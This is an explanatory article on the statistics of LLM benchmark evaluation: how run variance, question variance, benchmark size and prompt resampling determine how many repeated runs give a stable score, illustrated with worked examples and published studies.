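# Why the number of runs needed for a stable benchmark score depends on the model and the dataset

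## What a benchmark score estimates and when it counts as stable

Developers and researchers compare language models using benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with a rule for marking each answer. A model normally picks its words partly at random, so it can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Suppose an evaluator gives a model the same algebra problem ten times under the same conditions, and it answers correctly six times. A single attempt would have scored either 0 or 1. The ten attempts together suggest that the model solves the problem about 60% of the time. This estimate is rough, because a model that solved the problem exactly half the time would still get six or more out of ten right about 38% of the time.

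The pass probability $p_i$ is the long-run share of attempts in which a given model passes question $i$ under fixed settings. These settings include the prompt, the model version and the temperature, which controls how randomly the model chooses words. A question can be anything a benchmark grades as one item, from a multiple-choice problem to a long task for an agent (a model that works through many steps with tools). A run is one attempt at every question in the benchmark.

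If a model has pass probabilities of 1, 1, 0.6 and 0 on the four questions of a benchmark, the average is 65%. Each run yields either two correct answers (50%) or three (75%), so only the average over many runs approaches 65%. Researchers often call this average pass@1, the probability of solving a task in a single attempt. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, point out that most researchers estimate pass@1 from just one run, although the definition doesn't require that.

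The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the quantity it estimates. In the four-question example, it is about 12 points for one run, 4 for the average of ten runs and 1.2 for the average of a hundred. It is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of runs, so halving it takes four times as many runs. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the usual 95% confidence interval as the score plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. If evaluators repeated the whole set of runs many times and computed an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the quantity they were estimating.

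### These questions, or questions like these

That quantity can be either the fixed-benchmark score, which is what the model would average over endless runs on exactly these questions, or the population score, which is what it would average over all questions of the kind the benchmark samples. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), calls these benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy.

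A slightly larger example shows how far apart they can be. A benchmark has 100 questions. On half of them a model has a pass probability of 0.9, on the other half 0.3, so the fixed-benchmark score is 60%. Two kinds of variance are at work. The run variance, $w$, is the average of $p_i(1-p_i)$ over the questions, here 0.15, and it measures how much the answers to the same question change between runs. The question variance, $v$, is the variance of $p_i$ across questions, here 0.09. Repeated runs average away $w$ and do nothing to $v$. Treating the 100 questions as a random draw from a much larger pool gives these standard errors, in percentage points:

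| Runs | Fixed-benchmark score | Population score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.9 | 4.9 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| Endless | 0 | 3.0 |

With unlimited runs, the evaluator would know the fixed-benchmark score exactly but could still only place the population score between about 54% and 66%. Only adding questions would narrow that range, because another 100 questions from the same pool might by chance have contained 45 or 57 easy ones.

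Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, makes the same point with an example in which the answers have no randomness. Two models answer 100 true-or-false questions. One always gets the same 50 right, and the other always gets the same 52 right. The second model is certainly better on those questions, but the gap is very weak evidence that it is better on others, because chance in the selection of questions moves each count by about five. NIST's *New Report*, a web summary of the work by Keller and colleagues, notes that some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but not in generalized accuracy.

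Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested the shortcut of pooling all the answers from several runs as if each came from a separate question. With 99 programming problems and five runs per model, the pooled interval was about half as wide as it should have been for the population score and about twice as wide as it should have been for the fixed-benchmark score.

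Opinions differ on whether evaluators should estimate the fixed-benchmark score or the population score. Wang accepts the fixed-benchmark score only in special cases, such as a driving test with published questions or a list of open problems that somebody wants solved. NIST leaves the choice to the evaluator's purpose and urges evaluators to state it. Few benchmarks are random samples from a population, which complicates the choice. Zhou and colleagues, for example, used the most recent public problems from a coding website, and they call the population interpretation of their results an idealisation. Still, the question of how many runs are enough has a clear answer only for the fixed-benchmark score. For the population score, further runs barely improve the estimate after a certain point, which sometimes comes very early.

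### What "stable" can mean

Each extra run improves the estimate a little, so deciding when to stop requires a tolerance and a confidence level. A score is stable to within 1 point at 95% confidence if the average lands within 1 point of the fixed-benchmark score in 95 out of 100 repetitions of the full set of runs. The required number of runs, $R$, is the smallest number that achieves this. It is 58 in the 100-question example and 6 with 1,000 questions of the same mix.

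The number of runs needed depends heavily on how stability is defined. Blackwell, Barry and Cohn (2024), in *Towards Reproducible LLM Evaluation*, wanted a 95% prediction interval less than 0.01 wide. A confidence interval is a range for the long-run score, while their prediction interval is a range for the average someone else would get from the same number of new runs. Because the original average and the new one are both noisy, the prediction interval is about 1.4 times as wide. A total width of 0.01 also allows only half a percentage point on either side. By that standard, the 58 runs in the example become roughly 460. Two studies of the same model and benchmark can therefore report very different numbers of required runs and both be correct.

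Studies can't do endless runs, so they use a large finite number as the reference instead. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026), which scores models for safety on a scale from 0 to 100, uses ten. For the models it classes as safe, the typical gap to the ten-run reference falls from 8.3 points with one run to 0.9 with nine. Any noisy score would show this ninefold fall when the nine runs are drawn without repeats from the same ten, so it isn't evidence of fast convergence. Nine fresh runs would cut the error about threefold compared with one run.

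People often want to know which of two models is better, so the difference between their scores has to be stable. On a fixed benchmark, this difference includes the run-to-run noise of both models, so keeping it within the same tolerance takes about twice as many runs of each. For the population score, it helps to use a paired comparison, which takes the difference between the two models' scores on each question. The same questions tend to be hard for both models, and pairing cancels that shared difficulty. Wang calculates the effect for HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems, with models scoring near 50%. With one run each and no pairing, the smallest detectable gap is about 11 points. Either pairing or averaging over runs reduces it to 8, and doing both reduces it to between 2 and 4.

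When several models are compared, "stable" may refer to their ranking. The ranking can settle long before the scores do if the models are far apart, or long after if two of them are nearly level. In *Don't Pass@k*, Hariri, Samandar and colleagues (2025) simulated two models with true scores of 60.8% and 62.1% on 30 questions. After 80 runs, the models were in the right order 84% of the time, and it took about 199 runs to reach 95% confidence. With eleven real models on three mathematics competitions, the order settled after an average of 27 runs on BrUMO 2025 and 44 on HMMT 2025, but had not settled after 80 on AIME 2025. The number of runs needed depends on the gaps between neighbouring models as well as the noise, so adding a model can change it.

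Finally, an evaluator may want to measure consistency, or how reliably a model repeats its successes. Two common measures are pass@k, the probability that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the probability that all of them do. For the algebra problem, with a pass probability of 0.6, pass@2 is 0.84 and pass^2 is 0.36. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) instead average $(2\hat{p}_i-1)^2$ over tasks, where $\hat{p}_i$ is the observed share of runs that pass task $i$. This value is 1 for a task that the agent passes in every run or fails in every run, and 0 for a task that it passes in half of them.

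Unlike the score, consistency cannot be estimated from a single run. After one run, each task's observed pass rate is 0 or 1, so the measure used by Rabanser and colleagues rates every agent as perfectly consistent. With five runs it is still too high. At a pass probability of 0.6, the true value is 0.04, but five runs give 0.23 on average, and adding more tasks does not remove that bias. Other estimators correct for it. Zhou and colleagues use one for the run variance, and two or three runs were enough for their purposes.

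### The claim and the evidence for it

Lior, Habba and colleagues (2025) stated in *ReliableEval* that the number of runs needed for a stable score depends on both the model and the dataset. They made this claim about prompt resampling, where the evaluator repeats a test with randomly chosen wordings that keep the meaning. If they are right, no fixed number of runs suits every evaluation, and a number that worked for one model may be too few for another on the same benchmark.

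Models can have the same average score on two tasks but need more runs on one than on the other. NIST gives the example of two tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning problems, on which a group of models averaged about 83%. The models were less consistent across runs of the same question on the task about spotting logical fallacies than on the one about reading simple tables, and the fallacy questions differed less in difficulty. The fallacy task therefore has the larger run variance and needs more runs for the same number of questions.

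Repeated runs on fixed questions provide the most direct evidence because they let researchers estimate $w$ and $v$ separately. The intraclass correlation (ICC), $v/(v+w)$, is the share of single-run variance that comes from differences between questions. It is near 1 when a model nearly always passes or nearly always fails each question, and 0.375 in the 100-question example. *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (2025) reports ICCs from 64 attempts per question. For GPT-4o, the ICC was 0.30 on the hardest level of GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants, and 0.71 on FRAMES, which tests retrieval from the web. When both models had web search, the ICC on FRAMES was 0.74 for GPT-4o and 0.50 for GPT-5, the more accurate model. The ICC thus varied with both the dataset and the model, although the FRAMES figures come from only 50 questions.

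Other comparisons suggest the same thing but are harder to interpret. Zhou and colleagues found that, averaged over 16 models, about 80% of their programming problems had the same outcome in all five runs. In *AgentLens* (2026), which tests coding agents, 16 of 32 scenarios changed outcome over five runs. Coding agents may well be less consistent than models that write one short program, but *AgentLens* deliberately used a mid-range model that was "shaky enough" to expose variance, so an unknown part of the difference is due to that choice.

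The number of questions in a dataset also affects how many runs are needed. Blackwell and colleagues gave six models two sets of questions about compass directions. At default settings, every model met their threshold in fewer runs on the set of 5,760 questions than on the set of 100, where two of the six had not met it after 30 runs. *Jais 3* (2026), which describes a family of Arabic-centred models, likewise reports that scores varied most between runs on benchmarks with 100 or 180 questions.

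Evaluators already run small datasets more often than large ones. According to *When LLMs get significantly worse* (2026), in autumn 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis ran the 30 questions of AIME 2025 ten times and the more than 12,000 questions of MMLU-Pro, a broad knowledge test, once. The research group Epoch AI says that GPQA-Diamond, which has 198 questions, is usually run 8 to 32 times. These run counts depend on the size of the dataset but not on the model, so a model whose answers change between runs on half the questions gets as many runs as one whose answers hardly change.

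Evidence from prompt resampling needs separate treatment, because a new wording can change the pass probabilities themselves, and the number of runs needed is then different from the number needed for a fixed prompt. Experiments that change one setting at a time, such as the temperature, help explain why a model's results vary between runs. Potatmitis, Ramani and colleagues (2025), in *ReasonBENCH*, still found substantial differences between runs at temperature zero, where a model should always choose its most likely next word.

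## How the spread of pass probabilities sets the number of runs

The number of runs needed for a stable score depends on how many questions the benchmark has and on how far the model's pass probabilities are from 0 and 1. The variance of a single answer determines how much noise a question adds between runs. This variance is zero if the model always passes or always fails the question, and highest if it passes half the time.

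### The variance of a score

Count a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0. An answer to question $i$ then averages $p_i$ over many attempts. It lands $1-p_i$ above that average with probability $p_i$, and $p_i$ below it with probability $1-p_i$. The variance, which is the mean squared distance from the average, is therefore

$$p_i(1-p_i)^2 + (1-p_i)p_i^2 = p_i(1-p_i).$$

This equals 0.25 at a pass probability of 0.5, 0.09 at 0.9 or 0.1, and zero at 0 or 1.

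A score from $R$ runs averages $NR$ such answers. If the answers are independent, their variances add up, and dividing the sum of the answers by $NR$ divides its variance by $(NR)^2$. Each question contributes $R$ answers, so the variance of the score around the fixed-benchmark score is

$$\frac{1}{(NR)^2}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R\,p_i(1-p_i) = \frac{w}{NR}.$$

The standard error is the square root of this. To get the required runs, set $z$ standard errors equal to the tolerance $\varepsilon$ (with $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence) and solve for $R$:

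$$R = \frac{z^2\,w}{N\varepsilon^2},$$

rounded up. With $w = 0.15$, 100 questions and a tolerance of 1 point ($\varepsilon = 0.01$), the result is 57.6, hence the 58 runs quoted earlier for that example. Doubling the number of questions halves the required runs.

For the population score, the choice of questions adds to the error. If the questions are a random sample, the average of their pass probabilities has variance $v/N$. The law of total variance, a standard result in probability, allows the two parts to be added:

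$$\frac{v}{N} + \frac{w}{NR} = \frac{1}{N}\left(v + \frac{w}{R}\right).$$

Miller set out this split for language model evaluations in 2024, but the idea is about a century old. Fisher (1925) described the analysis of variance as "the separation of the variance ascribable to one group of causes" from the variance due to others. In the 1960s, psychologists extended it to exams under the name generalizability theory, which estimates how much of a candidate's mark comes from the choice of questions, the examiner or the day. Zhou and colleagues point out that repeated runs on a set of questions are the simplest design in that theory. The method can also handle more sources of variation. *Brittlebench* (2026) separates the effects of the question, its wording and the run, and shows the result is equivalent to a standard analysis of variance.

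### Two models with the same accuracy

Write $\mu$ for the average pass probability. Multiplying out the definition of $w$ shows that it equals the average of $p_i$ minus the average of $p_i^2$. The variance $v$ equals the average of $p_i^2$ minus $\mu^2$. When the two are added, the squared terms cancel:

$$w + v = \mu - \mu^2 = \mu(1-\mu).$$

Zhang, Cai and Chen (2025) use the same identity in *Beyond the Singular*, writing the run variance as $\mu - \mu^2 - \sigma^2$, where $\sigma^2$ is the question variance.

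Accuracy therefore fixes the total of the two variances but not how it divides between them. Here are three models that all score 50% on the same 100 questions:

| Pass probabilities | $w$ | $v$ | Runs for ±2 points at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on every question | 0.25 | 0 | about 24 |
| 0.9 on half, 0.1 on half | 0.09 | 0.16 | 9 |
| 1 on half, 0 on half | 0 | 0.25 | 1 |

These models would be tied on a leaderboard. A single run is not enough to distinguish them either, because each model gets about 50 answers right and 50 wrong.

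Real models show the same pattern, though less starkly. In the programming test by Zhou and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 54.1% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 53.3%. The run variance was 0.087 for Gemini and 0.042 for Claude, with 95% intervals that do not overlap. On those 99 problems, reaching a tolerance of 1 point takes 34 runs for Gemini and 17 for Claude.

A single run still gives an upper limit on the run variance $w$. Since $v$ cannot be negative, $w$ is at most $\mu(1-\mu)$. For a model with 95% accuracy, this limit is 0.0475, so on 100 questions it needs at most 5 runs for ±2 points, while a model with 50% accuracy could need up to 24. However, strong models often differ by less than 2 points, and the 95% model could need up to 73 runs for ±0.5 points.

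An evaluator can estimate $w$ more closely without repeated runs by assuming a shape for the spread of pass rates over questions. Wang found that the Beta distribution with parameters $\mu$ and $1-\mu$ fits this spread well when models of similar accuracy are grouped together. Under that distribution, $w$ and $v$ both equal $\mu(1-\mu)/2$. For a model at 54%, this gives 0.124, which is about 1.4 times the value measured for Gemini 2.5 Flash and three times the value measured for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Zhou and colleagues used a low temperature, which may explain part of the gap. The estimate is good enough for a first budget, but it depends only on $\mu$, so it misses differences in $w$ between models with the same accuracy.

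### One model on two datasets

At the same run variance, a dataset with fewer questions needs more runs. Suppose a model has a run variance of 0.10 on two benchmarks, one with 30 questions and one with 500. For a tolerance of 1 point at 95% confidence, the small benchmark needs about 128 runs and the large one needs 8. The total number of answers is about the same, a little over 3,800, because the formula fixes the product $NR$ for a given $w$ and tolerance.

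The run variance also differs between datasets, even when the model's accuracy is similar. Zhang and colleagues collected 50 answers per question from four open models on four benchmarks. Qwen 2.5 7B scored 53.0% on MMLU-Pro and 50.9% on MuSR, a set of 756 multi-step reasoning questions. Applying the identity to the published scores and standard errors gives a run variance of about 0.18 on MuSR and a little under 0.10 on MMLU-Pro. The model's pass probabilities were evidently much closer to 0.5 on MuSR than on MMLU-Pro.

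Qwen needs 10 runs on MuSR but only one on MMLU-Pro for a score that is stable to within ±1 point. Most of this difference arises because MMLU-Pro has 16 times as many questions. If MMLU-Pro had only 756 questions, like MuSR, it would need 5 runs. The remaining factor of two comes from the difference in how pass probabilities are spread across the questions in each dataset.

### The most that repetition can gain

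For the population score, endless runs reduce the variance from $(v+w)/N$ to $v/N$. The ratio of the two is the variance ceiling:

$$\frac{v+w}{v} = 1 + \frac{w}{v}.$$

In the earlier 100-question example, with $w = 0.15$ and $v = 0.09$, the ceiling is 2.7. The standard error can shrink by a factor of about 1.6, the square root of the ceiling, from 4.9 to 3.0 points, as in the earlier table. In the three-model example, the ceiling is infinite for the model with a pass probability of 0.5 on every question, 1.56 for the model with pass probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and 1 for the model whose answers never change. Zhou and colleagues measured ceilings between 1.05 and 1.71 on their programming problems.

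Miller works through a case where pass probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that $v = 1/12$ and $w = 1/6$. The ceiling is 3, so repetition can remove at most two thirds of the variance. Two runs remove one third, four remove half and six remove five ninths. Miller advises stopping once $w/R$ is much smaller than $v$. One concrete threshold is a standard error within 10% of its floor, which takes about $5w/v$ runs, or 8 in the 100-question example and 10 in Miller's.

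Miller advises against setting the temperature to zero to eliminate $w$, and the identity explains why. Suppose the pass probabilities on a true-or-false test are spread evenly between 0 and 1. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every probability above 0.5 becomes 1 and every one below becomes 0. The accuracy stays at 50%, so the total $w+v$ stays at 1/4, but all of it is now question variance. Repeated runs could have averaged away $w$, but they can't reduce the question variance, which has tripled. Setting the temperature to zero can also change the expected score. If the probabilities are spread evenly between 1/3 and 1, the score rises from 67% to 75%.

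Miller's alternative works for multiple-choice tests where the model answers in its first word or symbol. The evaluator reads the probability that the model assigns to the correct option, which is $p_i$. One pass over the questions is then as good as an unlimited number of runs, and $v$ doesn't change. The evaluator can't do this when the model reasons at length before it answers.

When two models are compared on a fixed benchmark, the variance of the difference between their scores is $(w_A/R_A + w_B/R_B)/N$. For the population of questions, a paired comparison adds $\omega^2/N$, where $\omega^2$ is the variance across questions of the difference between the models' pass probabilities. Pairing reduces the variance due to the questions but does not change the run variances, so repeated runs can reduce the total variance by a larger factor in a comparison than in a single score. If both models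 have evenly spread pass probabilities with a correlation of 0.5, then $\omega^2 = 1/12$ and the ceiling on this factor rises from 3 to 5.

Miller turns this into a formula for the number of questions needed to detect a true gap of $\delta$:

$$N = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2}+z_\beta)^2\left(\omega^2 + w_A/R_A + w_B/R_B\right)}{\delta^2}.$$

The two $z$ values are 1.96 and 0.84 for a 5% false-positive rate and an 80% chance of detection. With 198 questions and the variances just given, the smallest gap that one run of each model can detect is 12.9 points. Ten runs of each lower this to 6.8 points, and unlimited runs would lower it only to 5.7. To detect a 3-point gap, an evaluator would need 727 questions even with no run variance. Miller's own figures for these cases are somewhat higher because of an arithmetic error in the paper, which gives $\omega^2$ as 1/9.

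### What the intraclass correlation does and doesn't tell

The ICC, $v/(v+w)$, is the correlation between two answers to the same question across the benchmark. The variance ceiling is 1/ICC, so a model with an ICC of 0.5 has a ceiling of 2.

Its main use is to explain the pooling errors described earlier. Treating $NR$ answers as separate questions gives a variance of $(v+w)/(NR)$. The correct variance for the population score is larger by a factor of

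$$1 + (R-1)\,\mathrm{ICC},$$

which survey statisticians call the design effect. For the fixed-benchmark score, the correct variance is smaller than the pooled one by a factor of $1-\mathrm{ICC}$. The median ICC in the data of Zhou and colleagues is 0.744. With five runs, this predicts pooled intervals that are 1.99 times too narrow for one score and 1.98 times too wide for the other, in line with the twofold errors that they measured.

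A low ICC looks like a warning that the score needs many runs, but it isn't one by itself. The required runs depend on $w$ and $N$. The ICC contains no $N$, and it gives $w$ only in combination with the accuracy:

$$w = (1-\mathrm{ICC})\,\mu(1-\mu).$$

The number of runs needed depends on a model's accuracy as well as its ICC. A model that passes every question with probability 0.98 has an ICC of zero, the lowest possible value, because all the questions are equally hard for it. But its run variance is only 0.0196, so on 100 questions it needs 2 runs for ±2 points. The model with pass probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 has a higher ICC, 0.64, but needs 9 runs. At the ICC of 0.30 reported for GPT-4o on the hardest level of GAIA, a model would need 17 runs on 100 questions if its accuracy were 50%, but only 4 if it were 5%.

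Medical researchers met this problem in trials that randomise whole clinics instead of patients. *How should a cluster randomized trial be analyzed?* notes that the ICC of a yes-or-no outcome depends on how common the outcome is, and that estimates are often very imprecise when there are few clusters. Some statistical software reports a different ICC, measured on a hidden logistic scale, and *Intra-cluster and inter-period correlation coefficients for cross-sectional cluster randomised controlled trials* warns against putting it directly into design-effect formulas. The difference between the two ICCs can be large for accurate models. If the pass probability is 0.99 on half the questions and 0.90 on the other half, the ICC of the answers is 0.04 and the ICC on the logistic scale is about 0.30.

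### Estimating the two variances

One run gives $\mu(1-\mu)$ and no way to divide it. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which deals with benchmarks graded by language models, used three runs for this reason. Two are enough in principle. With $\hat p_i$ as the observed pass rate on question $i$ and $s^2$ as the variance of those rates across questions, Zhou and colleagues use

$$\hat w = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{R}{R-1}\,\hat p_i(1-\hat p_i), \qquad \hat v = s^2 - \frac{\hat w}{R}.$$

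With two runs, $\hat w$ is half the share of questions that one run gets right and the other gets wrong. If there are 18 such questions out of 100, the run variance is about 0.09.

Without the factor $R/(R-1)$, two runs would give half the true run variance, whatever the benchmark's size. This bias also affects $v$, and it matters most in comparisons, where $v$ is often small. Wang tested this on MATH500, a set of competition problems, with five answers per question. Without a correction, the estimated variances of a difference were still about 70% off with 2,000 resampled questions.

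Many evaluators instead estimate $w/N$ from the spread of the total scores across a few runs, which is valid but imprecise. In Wang's example, with five runs on 100 questions and a pass probability of 0.5 on every question, the variance of this estimate is about 500 times that of the question-by-question estimate. It is typically off by 70%, compared with 3% for the question-by-question estimate. A pass probability of 0.5 favors the question-by-question estimate, but even at 0.9 its typical error would be only around 12%.

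### Where the formulas fail

The formulas use the normal distribution to turn a standard error into a confidence level. The central limit theorem (CLT) justifies this for large samples, but it is unsafe with few questions. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated 80,000 small evaluations with one answer per question and true accuracies spread evenly from 0 to 1. Intervals meant to contain the true accuracy 95% of the time contained it 92.5% of the time with 100 questions, and less often with fewer. The method fails most clearly when a model gets a perfect score. With 20 out of 20, the estimated standard error is zero, so the usual interval runs from 100% to 100%. The Wilson interval, which Bowyer and colleagues recommend along with simple Bayesian ones, runs from 84% to 100%. They deliberately don't say how many questions are enough to make the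 normal approximation safe.

Repeating the questions only partly helps with this. On a fixed benchmark, the normal approximation depends on how many answers can vary between runs, and few can when most pass probabilities are near 0 or 1. Zhou and colleagues simulated 99 questions with five runs, and their 95% intervals for the fixed-benchmark score covered the true score 94.5% of the time when the ICC was 0.59 but 91.3% when it was 0.96. For the population score, a Wilson interval on the pooled answers would reintroduce the error described above, and in their simulations it covered the true value only 60% to 72% of the time.

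Two runs of a small benchmark can agree on every question even when the model needs many more runs. On a benchmark with 30 questions, a model whose answers disagree on 10% of questions on average would produce two runs in full agreement about 4% of the time. The estimate of $w$ would then be zero, and the required-runs formula would imply that no more runs are needed. The model's actual run variance would be 0.05, and it would need 64 runs for ±1 point.

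The assumption that answers are independent may not hold. Zhou and colleagues checked whether some of their five runs were systematically better than others and found no sign of this, with gaps of at most 1.4 points between runs. They note that their checks would miss a provider that stored an answer and returned it each time, which would make $w$ look close to zero and the ICC close to 1.

Errors shared by a whole run make scores vary more between runs than they would if answers were independent. The results of Zhang and colleagues seem to include an example. They report the gap between a model's best and worst single run, which for 50 independent runs should be about 4.5 times the standard error of one run. That predicts a gap of 1.3 points for Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro, which is what they found. For Llama 3.1 8B they found a gap of 10.0 points on the same benchmark, although independent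 answers would give only about 2 points even with the largest run variance its accuracy allows. Something probably affected entire runs, such as a fault in the set-up, but the paper doesn't discuss it.

If whole runs shift up and down together with variance $u$, the variance of the score becomes $w/(NR) + u/R$, and the required runs become

$$R = \frac{z^2}{\varepsilon^2}\left(\frac{w}{N} + u\right).$$

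Beyond a certain point, adding questions no longer reduces the number of runs needed. If a shift shared by all the answers in a run has a standard deviation of 1 point, measuring the score to within ±1 point takes at least 4 runs, even on a benchmark of 12,000 questions. The question-by-question estimate of $w$ leaves out this shift, but the spread of total scores includes it. Wang makes a related point about the random seeds used in training, which affect all of a model's answers together. It is useful to compute both estimates because a spread of totals far above $\hat w/N$ suggests that questions within a run share errors.

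Questions can also be related to each other, which affects the population score but not the fixed-benchmark score. Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, drew sets of 100 problems from GSM-Symbolic, where templates generate many versions of the same school mathematics problem. The standard deviation of the score was 2.7 points when each problem came from a different template, and 9.2 points when the set contained ten versions of each of ten templates. The design effect applies here with templates in place of questions and versions in place of runs. With a correlation of 0.74 between versions of the same template, it predicted a 2.8-fold increase in the standard deviation, but the measured increase was 3.5-fold. Qiu traced the difference to the limited pool of templates, and a formula that allowed for this predicted a 3.49-fold increase. Miller found that correcting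 for related questions tripled the standard error on DROP, which asks many questions about each passage, but raised it by only 10% on RACE-H, another reading test.

If answers can earn partial credit, with any mark between 0 and 1, $w$ becomes the average variance of the marks on the same question, and the formulas for the variance and the required runs still hold. However, $w+v$ is now at most $\mu(1-\mu)$, not always equal to it. For example, a model that always earns half marks has an accuracy of 50%, but both its variances are zero. The upper limit from a single run therefore still holds but may be far too high. According to Miller, the report on Meta's Llama 3 models used the pass/fail formula for fractional marks, which tends to make the intervals too wide. Some metrics, such as the F1 score, are not averages over questions. F1 combines the share of flagged items that are correct with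 the share of correct items that were flagged. For such metrics, Bowyer and colleagues simulate from a Bayesian model of the underlying counts.

When another language model grades the answers, part of the error may come from how that judge responds to the particular system it is grading. *Ask Which, Not How Good* shows that this part shrinks only with more judges, not with more questions. The same applies to other choices that stay fixed across runs. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, recommends either averaging over several temperatures and scoring methods or reporting how much the score changes between them.

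## Resampling experiments: convergence curves for models and datasets

Repeating a run with the same prompt measures the model's score for that prompt only. With prompt resampling, the average over runs converges to the model's score across all prompts with the same meaning.

Early work chose the number of resamplings by convention. *SEAM* (Lior, Caciularu et al., 2024) tested seven models on tasks that span several documents, such as summarising the news coverage of one event. Each run redrew the instructions, the order of the documents, the worked examples and their order, and the questions. *SEAM* used ten runs, a number taken from earlier work on prompt formatting. A year later, *ReliableEval*, by some of the same researchers, proposed a way to calculate the number.

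### The ReliableEval recipe

Lior and colleagues start from the set of all meaning-preserving prompts for a dataset and treat every prompt in it as equally likely. Let $\mu$ be the model's average score over this whole set and $\hat\mu_R$ its average over $R$ prompts drawn at random. The evaluation is reliable if

$$P\left(|\hat\mu_R-\mu|>\varepsilon\right)<\delta.$$

They propose $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\delta = 0.1$, so the estimate should be within 1 point at least 90% of the time. The definition also requires this accuracy for the variance of the score across prompts, but that adds almost no constraint at this tolerance. The largest variance they measured was 0.0051, so even an estimate of zero would have been within the tolerance.

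The recipe has four steps:

1. Choose the tolerance $\varepsilon$ and the risk $\delta$.
2. Decide which features of the prompt may vary.
3. Run one reference model on a large number of resamplings (they used 100) and treat its average as the true value. Draw many subsets of each size $n$ and measure how far their averages lie from the average of all 100. The required number is the smallest $n$ at which nearly all subsets fall within the tolerance.
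4. Draw that many prompts at random, run every model on all of them, and report the distribution of the scores.

"Nearly all" in the third step is stricter than the definition. With $\delta = 0.1$, the recipe keeps the deviations between the 5th and 95th percentiles and compares the largest with the tolerance. Because the deviations are absolute distances, discarding the smallest 5% has no effect, so 95% of the subsets have to land within 1 point instead of the 90% the definition requires. This raises the required number of runs by about 42%, since $(1.96/1.645)^2 \approx 1.42$.

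The experiment covered three benchmarks. For GPQA-Diamond and MMLU, the researchers varied the instructions, the order of the answer options, their labels (letters, numbers or Roman numerals) and the separators between them. MMLU is a multiple-choice test across 57 subjects, and every resampling used the same 5,700 of its questions. For SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions whose answers are graded by another language model, they varied the instructions, the worked examples and the markers around each question. They also drew a new set of 1,000 questions from about 4,000 for each resampling.

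### How many resamplings each model needed

Lior and colleagues tested five models, with Llama-3.3-70B as the reference. Llama's average converged at different speeds on the three benchmarks, and the five models' averages converged at different speeds on GPQA-Diamond. The paper cites these curves as evidence that the number of runs needed for a stable score depends on the model and the dataset.

The paper marks the minimum counts as dots on its curves and doesn't print them as numbers. It does print the variance of each model's score from one resampling to the next, rounded to four decimals. With $V$ for that variance in place of $w/N+u$, the earlier formula for the required runs becomes $R=z^2V/\varepsilon^2$. For ±1 point at 95% confidence, the printed variances give these counts:

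| Model | GPQA-Diamond | MMLU | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35 | at most 2 | 12 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 39 | 8 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 196 | 120 | 8 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 16 | at most 2 | 189 |
| Grok-3 | 12 | 4 | 8 |

Rounding makes the small entries imprecise, so a 4 could be anything from 2 to 6, but the large entries clearly show that the counts differ. DeepSeek needs 16 times as many resamplings as Grok on GPQA-Diamond but about as many on SimpleQA. Claude is among the steadiest models on two of the benchmarks and by far the least steady on the third. A model's count on one benchmark is therefore a poor guide to its count on another.

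The number of questions explains only part of this. If a change of prompt affected each question independently, $V$ could not exceed $\mu(1-\mu)/N$. On GPQA-Diamond, four models stay below that limit. DeepSeek's variance is about five times the limit there and more than 90 times the limit on MMLU, so some prompts must have made many of its answers right or wrong together. Adding questions does little to reduce this shared variation, as with the whole-run shifts described earlier. MMLU contributed 29 times as many questions as GPQA-Diamond, but DeepSeek's run count falls only from 196 to 120.

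The paper doesn't trace the cause, but formatting is one possibility. The example commands in Lior and colleagues' published code cut answers off at 30 tokens (words or pieces of words), so a model could lose marks on many questions if the prompt leads it to explain itself before answering. If that happened, the high counts for DeepSeek and Claude would reflect the combination of model, prompt and marking rule more than how well the models understand reworded questions.

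For SimpleQA, drawing 1,000 new questions each time produces a variance of roughly 0.00015 to 0.00025 at these accuracies, even if the prompt wording makes no difference. Four of the five models have reported variances between 0.0001 and 0.0003, so their counts are weak evidence of prompt sensitivity. Only Claude's variance of 0.0049 is clearly too large to come from the choice of questions.

The models also ran at different temperatures, from 0 for Llama and Claude to 1 for GPT-4o, following common practice for each. The paper leaves the effect of temperature largely to future work, but it can't account for the extreme cases, since Claude's scores on SimpleQA were erratic at temperature 0 and DeepSeek ran at 0.3.

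Even moderate variances can change which model seems better. On GPQA-Diamond, GPT-4o averaged 41% with a standard deviation of 3 points, and Claude averaged 43% with a standard deviation of 2. If their scores vary independently, GPT-4o scores higher on about three prompts in ten. Lior and colleagues warn that a developer could pick a prompt that supports the ranking they prefer.

### Whether one model can set the number for others

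Running the reference model 100 times cost $420 for Llama-3.3-70B and $60 to $100 for each of the other four models. To reduce this expense, Lior and colleagues suggest using a small model to find how many resamplings a larger one needs. They compared Llama-3.1-8B, which runs on a single graphics card, with Llama-3.3-70B. On all three benchmarks the smaller model needed at least as many resamplings, so its count was an upper bound for the larger one.

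That check covers only one pair of models from one family. The number of runs may carry over between models that share much of their training, but the comparison gives no reason to expect the same across developers. The recipe relies on a broader assumption, because its third step takes the number from one reference model and its fourth applies it to all the others.

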